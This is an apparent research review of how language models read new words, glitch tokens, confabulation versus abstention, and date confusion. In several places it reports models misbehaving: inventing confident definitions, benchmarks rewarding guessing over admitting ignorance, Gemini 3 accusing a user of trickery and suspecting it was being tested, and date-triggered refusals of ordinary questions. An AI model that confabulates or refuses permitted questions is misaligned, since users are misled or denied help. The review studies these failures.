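Isolating the effect of the split requires changing the tokens and nothing else. Lesci and colleagues came close by using the order in which BPE adds entries to its vocabulary. If a developer stops at 32,000 entries, the 31,999th string gets its own token and the 32,001st doesn't, although the two are about equally common. By comparing strings on either side of the limit, they estimated that having its own token made a string about 2.7 times as probable in models with 850 million weights, and up to 17 times as probable in much smaller ones. The split therefore affects how readily a model produces a string, but this result doesn't show whether it also affects the meaning the model assigns.

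Busigin and Pinter's artificial splits are closer to a test of meaning, because the same model succeeded or failed on the same word depending on how it was split. But a tokenizer would not normally split those words that way, so the model had not been trained on those splits. Neither experiment shows how many new words a model would define correctly if its tokenizer had split them differently.

### Under-trained tokens

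A separate and rarer fault comes from under-trained tokens, which are vocabulary entries that rarely appear in the training data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains that these tokens occur too few times for the model to form stable embeddings. The model may then produce erratic or irrelevant output when one appears. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) attributes a well-known early case in GPT models, the Reddit username "SolidGoldMagikarp", to skewed data.

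A string can be common enough to get its own token but too rare for the model to learn. Some of these strings are common only in a few unusual places. In StarCoder2, a model for writing code, *From Where Words Come* (2026) traced 44 per cent of the under-trained tokens it examined to variable names and parts of them, many of which came from a few large code collections. Other strings are left over from building longer tokens. Tang and colleagues give the example of "rastructure", which a tokenizer creates as a step towards "Infrastructure" but which almost never appears by itself. The tokenizer's design also affects how many under-trained tokens there are. *MUTANT* (2025) trained two tokenizers on the same text, and one left far fewer such tokens than the other.

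Tang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a token can itself cause a misreading. When they asked a model about "fortawesome", a name connected with a library of website icons, it described a game about building forts. When they wrote "fort awesome" with a space, it described the icon library. The model also gave the relevant answer when they replaced the faulty token with ordinary tokens that spell the same string, without changing the original text or the model's weights.

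Across ten models, this kind of replacement repaired 85 per cent of the tokens classed as faulty. A token counted as faulty if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and Llama 3.1 8B failed at least one of these tests on 17 per cent of its vocabulary. This definition is broad, because a model can miscount the letters of a word that it understands.

Under-trained tokens persist in recent models, and Tang and colleagues cite reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. But such tokens are unlikely to explain why a model misreads a new word, because its pieces usually occur in many other words.

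### How Chinese neologisms are built

Chinese is useful for studying how word formation affects understanding because its speakers coin words in ways that have no close English counterpart. For CNeo-Bench, Zhao and colleagues collected 4,759 neologisms, mainly from online slang dictionaries and meme encyclopedias, and kept only those that appeared in at least five posts on the social platform RedNote. Three annotators sorted the neologisms into nine types. The researchers asked 18 models to define each one without context and used another model to grade the answers. Its grades matched those of human graders on 95 per cent of a sample of 1,000.

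The table gives the percentage of correct definitions from GPT-5.1, Kimi-K2.5 (the best of the 18 models), and three native speakers familiar with internet slang. The speakers defined up to 100 words of each type. Pinyin is the standard way of writing Chinese in Latin letters.

| Type | Example | Words | GPT-5.1 | Kimi-K2.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinyin initials | "yyds", for a phrase meaning "forever legendary" | 192 | 47.4 | 76.6 | 91.0 |
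| English initials | "ACG", for anime, comics and games | 58 | 74.1 | 79.3 | 84.5 |
| Sound-alike characters | "rain girl no melon", which sounds like "none of your business" | 377 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 94.0 |
| Sound-alike numbers | "886", for "bye-bye" | 29 | 44.8 | 72.4 | 82.8 |
| New words | "keyboard warrior" | 1,161 | 49.1 | 66.1 | 87.0 |
| New senses | "fish farming", for keeping several romantic prospects | 850 | 54.9 | 67.1 | 83.0 |
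| Split characters | the character for "okay" written as its two halves | 23 | 21.7 | 82.6 | 95.7 |
| Set phrases from memes | a taunt for someone who has run out of material | 1,667 | 52.7 | 67.6 | 78.0 |
| Foreign borrowings | the Japanese word for a school's cultural festival | 402 | 42.5 | 61.7 | 80.0 |
| All | | 4,759 | 50.9 | 67.7 | 85.6 |

The overall figure for people gives small types more weight than they have in the full collection. Correcting for that lowers the figure to about 83 per cent, which is still well above any model's.

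GPT-5.1 scored 5 points below Kimi-K2.5 on English initials but 29 points below it on pinyin initials, even though both are short strings of Latin letters. Exposure to Chinese internet writing probably explains more of the difference than the form of the words. The scores mix words from before and after each model's cutoff, so a low score could mean a model never saw a word, saw it too rarely or failed to decode it. Zhao and colleagues also ran the models without extended reasoning. That reasoning might have helped with words a model could decode step by step, such as "886".

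They next looked at the 1,058 words, about 22 per cent of the collection, that GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 had all failed to define. The researchers retested the models with example sentences for each word, which another model had written from the correct definition and people had then filtered. Given one sentence, the models could correctly define 37 to 50 per cent of the words, depending on the model, and three sentences raised this to 53 to 67 per cent.

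Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models already had the necessary knowledge and that the sentences activated it. The sentences may also simply have supplied the meaning, since their writer could see the definition. For the words that remained unsolved, the researchers suggest that training may need to represent the sounds and shapes of characters explicitly. The lack of such training can explain only a small part of the problem, because just 75 of the 1,058 words use sound-alike characters, sound-alike numbers or split characters, while at least a third of the 1,058 remained unsolved for every model.

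### Describing a word and restoring its source

For those three types, the researchers also asked models to write the original expression behind the neologism. Models often failed even when they had defined the word correctly. Kimi-K2.5 failed to give the original for 28 per cent of the sound-alike Chinese expressions it could define, and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, failed for 54 per cent of those it could define.

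A model can explain a neologism correctly without identifying the expression it came from. Kimi-K2.5 correctly explained a Chinese neologism written with the characters for "stone", "happy" and "ambition", which are pronounced much like "shi le zhi" ("lost one's wits"). But when the researchers asked for the original expression, it answered "shi zhi", which means dementia. For "3q", which imitates the sound of the English "thank you", it gave the Chinese word for thanks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to training text, which shows neologisms in use but rarely links them to their sources.

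Some of the researchers' own examples don't fit this account. Kimi-K2.5 wrote out the exact source expression in its definition of the "lost one's wits" pun, so it knew the link. The prompt and scoring may have contributed to the failures. The prompt for sound-alike expressions told models to prefer the most common and natural everyday phrase, which could encourage a paraphrase, and the scoring accepted only an exact match, so one extra character made an answer wrong. The results do show a gap between describing an expression and restoring its source, but the size of that gap depends partly on how the researchers set up the task.

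### What a definition adds in Korean

In Korean, too, how well models define a word correlates with how the word was formed. Among words coined before their training cutoffs, the proprietary models that Kim and colleagues tested defined 39 per cent of those made with an affix, 36 per cent of compounds, 28 per cent of blends and 23 per cent of abbreviations. These differences shrink among words that are equally easy to understand from their parts, so the clues those parts give to the meaning seem to matter more than the type of word formation. Kim and colleagues didn't record how tokenizers split the words, so the results don't show whether tokenization had an effect.

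A model can be misled when a new word divides plausibly into existing ones. The Korean word "naesegabul" is an abbreviation of a longer phrase, but it also divides into the words for "afterlife" and "an advance on wages", and a model read it that way. Another error involved the Korean for "taco trade", where "taco" is an acronym for "Trump always chickens out".

Kim and colleagues also tested whether models could identify how speakers had built a word. For each of 1,332 words, a model chose between compounding, adding an affix, blending, abbreviation and fusion with a grammatical ending, or answered that the word could not be broken down. Each model did this once with the word alone and once with its correct definition. For words from before the cutoff, the definition raised the average score of the proprietary models by 3.3 points, from 53.9 to 57.2 per cent. For later words, it raised the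 average by 10.8 points, from 48.5 to 59.3 per cent.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a model already has a fixed analysis of a familiar word and does not revise it when given the correct definition. A simpler explanation is that the definition of a familiar word adds nothing the model hasn't already learned. Both explanations predict the result for older words, where the definition added only 0.2 points for words that models could already define, compared with 5.3 points for those they couldn't. The simpler one does not explain why models scored higher on the later words once they had the definition, but the difference is only 2.1 points, and ten of the thirteen models were tested on fewer than 160 later words.

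The boundaries between word-formation categories are also unclear. When Kim and colleagues gave four models each word's actual parts as well as its definition, the three strongest corrected only 20 to 31 per cent of their remaining errors on older words. In the most persistent errors, models confused affixation with compounding or abbreviations with blends, and human annotators also disagreed about these distinctions.

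### New senses of old words

Semantic neologisms are existing words with new senses, so their form is familiar and the tokenizer handles them as it always has. In CNeo-Bench, GPT-5.1 often recognised a new sense that it could not define. When given four sentences containing the same word, it picked the one using the new sense 96.5 per cent of the time, but it correctly defined only 54.9 per cent of the same words.

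The choice is easy even for a reader who knows only a term's ordinary meaning. In the question about "fish farming", three of the sentences mention a garden pond, a grandfather who feeds his fish every morning, and a farm that also keeps chickens and ducks. In the fourth, a woman flirts with several people at once and her friends say that she is fish farming. The fourth sentence is clearly the odd one out, and it nearly explains the new meaning. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, chose correctly 91.0 per cent of the time but could define only 19.3 per cent of the words. High scores on this test therefore mainly reflect an ability to recognise when the ordinary meaning doesn't fit.

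Even the definition scores may be higher than users should expect, because the prompt identified each word as a neologism or internet slang. Users seldom give that hint, and a model can't infer it from the spelling of a word such as "gammon".

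## When do models invent a meaning instead of admitting ignorance?

If nothing in the prompt hints that a word is new, a model may answer as though the word had been in its training data. Whether it does seems to depend on how closely the word resembles words in that data and on what the model's developers rewarded in training.

### Four responses to an unknown word

Suppose renters coin the verb "lensfish" for advertising a flat with wide-angle photographs, and a user asks a model what the word means without giving any context. The model can abstain by saying it doesn't know the word. It can offer a guess and label it as one, for instance that "lensfish" resembles "catfish" and might mean deceiving someone with pictures. It can confabulate, for instance by confidently stating that lensfishing is a way of spotting trout through a glass-bottomed box. Or it can silently substitute something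 it knows, such as fisheye lenses, and explain that as if the user had asked about it.

A user who gets an abstention or a marked guess knows to look the word up, but a confabulation looks just like a correct definition. Substitution can be even harder to catch, because what the model writes may be true of something else, or may have been true a year earlier. One example is the misreading of the Korean for "taco trade", which Kim and colleagues attribute to an established word with the same spelling as the acronym.

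Abstaining is the safest response but not always the most useful. The proprietary models in KoAGE could define about a fifth of the most transparent words coined after their cutoffs, so a model that always abstained would withhold some good guesses.

Researchers don't all use "confabulation" in the same way. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves it for errors that persist however the model is used, and suggests that the model lacks the fact or can't retrieve it. The paper calls an error a "semantic illusion" if the model can correctly answer an equivalent question. Rewording a question about a word coined after the cutoff may lead the model to guess better or abstain, but the model has no memory of the word to retrieve.

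### How a model recognises a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal sign of familiarity in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal lists of numbers into many features, each of which is inactive most of the time and tends to respond to one kind of content. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong.

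Some features responded almost only to known entities and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four entity types. The best known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan", and the best unknown-entity feature was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguished the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested 283 titles of songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. The unknown-entity features were active more often on these and the known-entity features less often, although some of the titles may have overlapped with the training data.

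To see whether the features affect what a model writes, Ferrando and colleagues turned them up while asking it 100 questions about unknown entities. The smaller Gemma 2 model normally declined to answer some of these questions. It declined nearly all of them when the researchers turned up the unknown-entity feature, and far fewer than normal when they removed that feature from the model's weights. The model normally declined to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when they turned up the known-entity feature. The effects were similar but weaker in two larger models.

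The features also affect recall. Some attention steps late in the model fetch facts about a name, and they give less weight to unknown names. Turning up the unknown-entity feature reduced that weight even for known names.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before the post-training that teaches a model to decline to answer. Post-training therefore seems to have linked declining to a familiarity signal that the model already had. That signal is imperfect. When the researchers asked the model "Are you sure you know" an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. They also found a feature related to uncertainty that differed between correct and incorrect answers, but given one of each, it would distinguish them only about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

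Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traces how its parts connect. When the model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". Batkin isn't a known athlete, but the name of a sport is most likely to come next. In a chat, the same model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

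Anthropic's researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format activates these features, so the model declines by default, but a familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress them. When the researchers artificially activated the suppressing features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Other results fit this explanation less well. Turning up the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

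### Half-familiar names and familiar words

A slightly familiar name can switch off a model's default of declining to answer, even when the model hasn't learned the answer. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

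Karpathy's name activated several of the known-entity features, though more weakly than Jordan's did. That was enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model began an answer even though it apparently couldn't recall his papers. It then named a famous deep learning paper, a plausible title for a researcher known for deep learning. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the known-entity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

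A model can also recognise an entity but get facts about it wrong. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Steering the model's entity features still worked in such cases.

Words coined shortly before a model's cutoff probably appear in only a few pages of its training data, which may be enough for the model to recognise them but not to define them. If words work as names do, models might invent meanings for these words more often than for words coined after the cutoff, which should be plainly unfamiliar.

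A new sense of an old word may never trigger the default of admitting ignorance. "Gammon" is familiar as a kind of ham, so whatever mechanism marks words as familiar should be fully active. A sentence in which ham doesn't fit could still indicate that the word has another meaning, but "What is a gammon?" provides no such context. This is an inference from experiments on names, since neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Anthropic's researchers tested new senses of ordinary words.

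### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, argue that pretraining makes such errors likely and that the usual way of scoring models then preserves them.

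The training text offers no pattern for predicting an arbitrary fact such as a birthday, so a model gives a wrong date about the same probability as the right one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derived a lower limit on the resulting errors, which Kalai and colleagues later extended. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The limit depends on facts that appear only once because their number indicates how many others are missing from the text. New words are less arbitrary than birthdays because their parts often hint at their meaning, but an opaque abbreviation is almost as arbitrary.

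Post-training could teach the model to abstain, but most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of defining a new word correctly. Guessing scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing would still score higher at a 1 per cent chance, so a model never gains by abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

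Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from guessing is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. The model with a 30 per cent chance would then expect 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points from guessing, so it should abstain. With a 90 per cent chance it would expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer.

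The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how strongly benchmark scores shape a model's behaviour. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under both kinds of scoring and compare them. Developers also discourage guessing. Google's report on Gemma 2, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, says that training examples encouraging the model to decline improved its scores for factual accuracy.

### What current models do when they may abstain

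*FinCutBench* (2026) used 1,800 multiple-choice questions about finance from January to September 2026 to measure what current models lose by abstaining. Each model answered every question three times when it had to pick one of four answers, and three times with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The table gives percentages of all responses. The last three columns cover the version with the fifth option, and the final column is calculated from the two before it.

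| Model | Right when forced to choose | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8 | 96.4 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7 | 87.4 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5 | 84.6 | 10.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6 | 82.9 | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0 | 63.7 | 18.9 | 17.4 |

Recent models can evidently abstain when the instructions allow it, and GPT-6 Astra was almost never wrong when it did answer. Under ordinary scoring, however, its score falls from 53.8 per cent when it is forced to choose to 3.5 per cent when it is allowed to abstain. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, Astra would do better by abstaining, averaging about 0.03 points per question instead of −0.85.

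However, Astra must have had some relevant knowledge about many of the questions it declined, since random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra was far less likely to abstain than GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of the same generation from the same developer, so abstention doesn't depend only on how new a model is.

These results may also understate how often models invent meanings in ordinary use. A visible "I don't know" option signals that abstaining is acceptable, and people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar word rarely include one.

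A model can also abstain for reasons other than ignorance. It may decline to define an obscene new word that it could define correctly, because its developer's policy forbids the topic. *Know2Guess* (2026), another benchmark, distinguishes such refusals from admissions of ignorance and reports unnecessary abstentions separately from useful ones.

### Explaining sayings that nobody says

In April 2025, people discovered they could type a made-up phrase into Google, add the word "meaning", and get a confident explanation from AI Overviews, the generated answers shown with search results. The most famous example was "You can't lick a badger twice". According to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, the generated explanation was that you can't trick the same person twice. A writer for the technology site Android Authority got similar results with other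 invented phrases, even though the same page showed that Google had found no results for the exact words.

Engadget granted that the explanation sounded like a logical attempt, and Orland (2025), in *Google search's made-up AI explanations for sayings no one ever said, explained*, partly defended some of the answers. The defence has merit because "lick" can mean to defeat and the phrase resembles a proverb about learning from experience, so many people would probably interpret it in much the same way. The error was to present the phrase as an established saying. A short warning that it didn't seem to be one would have made clear that the explanation was a guess.

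The query encourages the error, because people normally add "meaning" to phrases they have seen somewhere. The empty search results should have counted against the assumption that the phrase was in use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model with a search engine still has an incentive to guess, since ordinary scoring rewards a guess even when the search finds nothing useful. The badger phrase and similar examples are anecdotes, though. People shared the funniest failures, and nobody counted how often the system declined to explain a phrase.

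### A model whose training text ends in 1930

Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, is an extreme case of reading new things through old patterns. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on English books, newspapers, patents and other text from before 1931. They then measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times* were under the model. Improbability rose for events after the cutoff, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then stayed roughly flat.

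When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, because the filter meant to keep later text out of its training data had let some through. It gave his time in office as 1933 to 1937, although he was president until 1945. It also dated two of the three laws it listed, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act, to 1935, although both passed in 1933. The answer mixed correct and incorrect details and expressed no doubt, much as a model might define a word that appeared only a few times in its training data.

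Old patterns can also work well when the context is informative. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on the same period a few short programs in Python, which dates from 1991, and asked for new ones. One example encoded a message by shifting every letter five places forward, and the model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were this simple, and models trained on modern text did far better.

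Words that existed in 1930 but later gained new meanings would probably be harder for talkie. A "computer" was then a person who did calculations for pay. If someone asked talkie what a computer costs, it could sensibly reply with a wage. The old meaning would give it no reason to abstain, though Levine and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Invented words and real new ones

WinoDict used invented words to test understanding, but such words can also show whether a model admits ignorance. Another early benchmark, *ALCUNA* (2023), used invented organisms with made-up attributes, mainly to test how well models could understand new knowledge and reason with it alongside knowledge from their training.

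*PhantomBench* (2026) directly tests whether models abstain when asked about made-up terms. It combines words and word fragments from existing concepts into plausible new terms, discards any that appear in a web-scale collection of text, and asks models about the rest in prompts of varying difficulty. The invented terms include technical vocabulary and names of specific things, such as a journal or an event. Because the terms have no meaning, any confident definition is a confabulation, so the answers are easy to grade.

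Invented terms are an imperfect substitute for real neologisms because they have no correct meaning. When a model infers the definition of a real new word from its parts, it may be right. A model that answers "there is no such thing" is correct about an invented term but wrong about a real one that appeared after its cutoff, just as it is wrong when it denies that a recent event took place.

*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer from retrieved documents, counts an answer as an abstention only if the model acknowledges that it lacks the information. A document written before an item existed can't show that the item doesn't exist now, so the benchmark puts unsupported claims that something doesn't exist in a separate category, even if the model then describes something similar. The definition of abstention also excludes unsupported answers, so a useful guess marked as a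 guess would probably get no credit.

None of this evidence shows how often models invent meanings for real new words. The dated Korean words that Kim and colleagues collected would be the best test, but the published scores count "don't know" as an error. In one comparison, GPT-5.6 sol saw 53 words from after its cutoff without any context, and defined 23 per cent of them exactly and 15 per cent partly. The other 62 per cent could be mostly admissions of ignorance or mostly invented definitions. For Claude Sonnet 5, that share was 74 per cent of 55 words.

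No study appears to have published how often models invent a meaning instead of answering "don't know" for words with known coinage dates after their cutoff. Kim and colleagues could probably calculate this from the answers they already have, by separating "don't know" from wrong definitions. Breaking the results down by year of coinage would also show whether models invent meanings more often for half-familiar words from just before their cutoff than for words they have never seen.

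## Why do some models take real news for fiction?

Some models dismiss real events as made up when the events happened after their training cutoff. The best-known case involves Gemini 3, which Google released on November 18, 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access a day early and told the model that the year was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model, whose pretraining data ended in 2024, accused him of trickery. When he showed it articles and pictures from 2025, it replied that they were AI-generated and listed details that supposedly gave them away.

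Karpathy then realised that he hadn't turned on the search tool. Once he did, the model accepted the date and replied, "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now," as quoted in BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. He also suspected that he was using an early version with outdated instructions. If so, the model's doubts were not very surprising, because it had only its training text and a stranger's word to go on.

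But users kept publishing similar cases into 2026, including some in which Gemini had both search results and the correct date. In February, one user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War, and it gave the right name. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, which Google shows to users in summarised form, the model treated the search results' 2026 dates and mentions of a second Trump presidency as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". When the same user asked about the vice president hosting a podcast, the model called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and concluded that someone was testing how it handled news from the future. It took the date in its instructions, February 12, 2026, as further evidence of a test.

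Another user, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit her work. Its reasoning treated the newsletter as fiction set in 2025 and expressed doubt that GPT-5 was a real model. The edits it returned showed no sign of this.

These excerpts are anecdotes. People publish the strangest cases without counting the ordinary ones, and Gemini's final answers were mostly sensible. But the excerpts show that a model can still have date confusion when it is given the right date. Date confusion is the belief that the present is near the training cutoff, which makes later material look false, fictional or like a test.

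A model can even misplace dates from before its cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a case from September 2025, in which the programmer Simon Willison asked Google's image model Nano Banana about events in December 2024. The model replied that December 2024 was in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025. Many models also give an earlier cutoff than their developers do. Pęzik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 gave a cutoff nine months earlier than the one Anthropic gives.

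Lower accuracy on recent news does not by itself show date confusion. In *RealFactBench* (2025), a test of fact-checking, GPT-4o classified 70 per cent of claims from before 2024 correctly but only 49 per cent of the newest ones. It may have labelled true news false, labelled false news true, or guessed. Detecting date confusion requires measuring which year a model treats as the present.

### Two measures of the current year

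Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University measured this in two ways. The first uses verb tense. People write "In 1960 there was" but "In 2060 there will be", so a model's choice of verb shows whether it treats a year as past. The researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of the past forms "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". They repeated this for other years.

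A model's associative current year is the first year for which it gives present and future verb forms together a higher probability than past forms. Suppose that after "In 2022 there", a model gives past forms a probability of 70 per cent and present and future forms 25 per cent. If it gives past forms 40 per cent and the others 55 per cent after "In 2023 there", its associative current year is 2023. Finding this year doesn't require asking the model for the date, and its output may never include one.

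The researchers applied this test to 13 base models. The associative current year differed from the year of the training cutoff by 10 months on average, compared with 2.7 years for Cheng and colleagues' method for estimating cutoffs. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was one or two years early in eight, and was a year late in one. The early results are consistent with training data containing little text about the last months before a cutoff. The shift from past to present also appeared when the researchers reworded the test and when they put the verb before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in 2019".

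The year implied by a model's verbs, its associative current year, seems to come from its pretraining text. In the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, this year was 2021 after the first stage of pretraining and 2023 after the second. Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted how often each year appeared with each tense in a sample of the text. Based on exact phrases such as "In 2015 there was", the year implied by the text moved from 2020 in the first stage to 2024 in the second.

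The second measure, the declarative current year, is the average year a model gives when asked directly with ten prompts, such as "Write a story about the current year, starting with the current year". After pretraining, the small OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, it answered 2023 every time.

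Two experiments showed that the model learned from SFT to name a single year, and that the years in the training examples determined which one. In the first, the researchers removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which eliminated nearly all mentions of years. The model still learned to give a consistent answer, but the answer was 2021. In the second, they added the same amount to every four-digit number in the examples, and the model's stated year moved by that amount.

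The two measures seem to depend on different processes inside the model, even though both fall within about a year of the cutoff after SFT. In a larger OLMo 2 model, the researchers found a small part of the internal representation of a year that controlled the tense. When they copied this part from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, the verb usually changed to match the copied year. They found no comparable mechanism for the direct question. The parts of the network that mattered there varied with the prompt's wording ("the current year" or "the date today") and its format (a question or a phrase to complete).

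Models' knowledge of events was further behind than either measure. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 models about the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the correct answer as of the cutoff only 4 per cent of the time, a real but older answer 81 per cent of the time, and an invalid answer 15 per cent of the time. In another test, the models mostly chose past-tense verbs after phrases naming future events, including the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. A year written in digits therefore affected the verb much more than an event from the same year did. If larger models work the same way, an explicit date may do more than a news story's content to make the story look like fiction, though the researchers did not test this.

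### Telling a model what year it is

The easiest remedy is to state the date in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Google's advice to developers for Gemini 3, as copied in Tabbit's *google official structured prompting agent workflow*, includes the line "Remember it is 2026 this year" and another giving the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025.

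Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this remedy on the small OLMo 2 model, using the line "The current year is" followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. After training on examples that included such a line, the model gave the stated year in 94.6 per cent of the 351 cases when asked directly, but the year implied by its verbs matched the stated year in only 1.7 per cent. Without this training, the figures were 50.7 and 1.4 per cent.

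They also tried changing the model itself, using either SFT on examples with shifted years or weight editing, which directly changes selected weights to alter a particular association. One set of edits targeted the year the model outputs, and a separate set targeted the link between years and tenses. Each cell in this table gives the year in the model's output, then the year implied by its verbs.

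| Target year | Year given in the prompt | SFT on shifted years | Edits to the stated year | Edits to the verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
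| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Every method meant to change the year a model states did so easily. Only weight editing reliably changed the model's verb tense, and those edits left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. A model can therefore correctly answer "2041" when asked for the year while still using the future tense for events in 2030.

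But the 1.7 per cent figure makes prompting look worse than it is for ordinary use. Most of the 351 target years were decades away from the cutoff, and no company would give its chatbot a date that far off. The verbs implied a year between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt said, so at most 12 targets could have matched, and some could have matched by chance. About six did match, including 2029. Still, a prompt that moves the date forward by a year or two might shift the verbs about as far as needed.

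The researchers also told five models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family each target year in the same way. Three always stated the right year, but in two of those the verbs matched it only about 1 per cent of the time or less. In the third and largest, with 27 billion weights, they matched 53.3 per cent of the time. The researchers did not test Gemini 3 and measured only verb tense, so a link between a lagging tense and a belief that news is fake is plausible but unproven.

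Stating the date can also have side effects. Many open models come with a template that inserts today's date into the system prompt. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) gave six models test questions whose answers didn't depend on the date, and changed only the date in the prompt. When they switched between two dates in 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. These changes mostly cancelled out, so accuracy moved by only about two points.

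Zahran and colleagues then searched the years 0 to 9999 for the most disruptive dates. Some of these dates greatly reduced the accuracy of two Llama models from Meta, and one in the year 3846 lowered accuracy on one test by 36.5 points. The losses came mostly from refusals triggered by the date. No date between 2024 and 2026 caused a comparable loss in these models, so an ordinary current date seems unlikely to make them refuse often.

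### Tracing date confusion in Gemini

All models have a cutoff, so the cutoff can't by itself explain why date confusion seems so pronounced in Gemini. In 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team tried to find out which part of Gemini's training causes the confusion. They used 800 prompts that asked a model to summarise documents dated 2026. A second model counted how often the first expressed doubt, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year was 2026.

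Gemini 3 Flash had this trait after pretraining and SFT alone, but Ai2's Olmo 3 did not. The difference could come from the pretrained models, the prompts used in SFT, or the example responses to those prompts. Developers often have another language model, called the teacher, write these responses.

The team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data and prepared several sets of responses to them. One set was the responses Ai2 originally used, written by the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The researchers then trained copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on the same prompts with different responses.

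The copy trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses showed date confusion, while the copy trained on Olmo's original responses did not. Training on Kimi and GLM responses gave supporting evidence, because copies with less confused teachers were also less confused. All of these copies doubted the date less often than their teachers did.

This is good evidence that the responses were the immediate cause, since the prompts were the same in every set and only the responses differed. Pretraining cannot have fixed the trait permanently, because the same pretrained model could end up with or without it.

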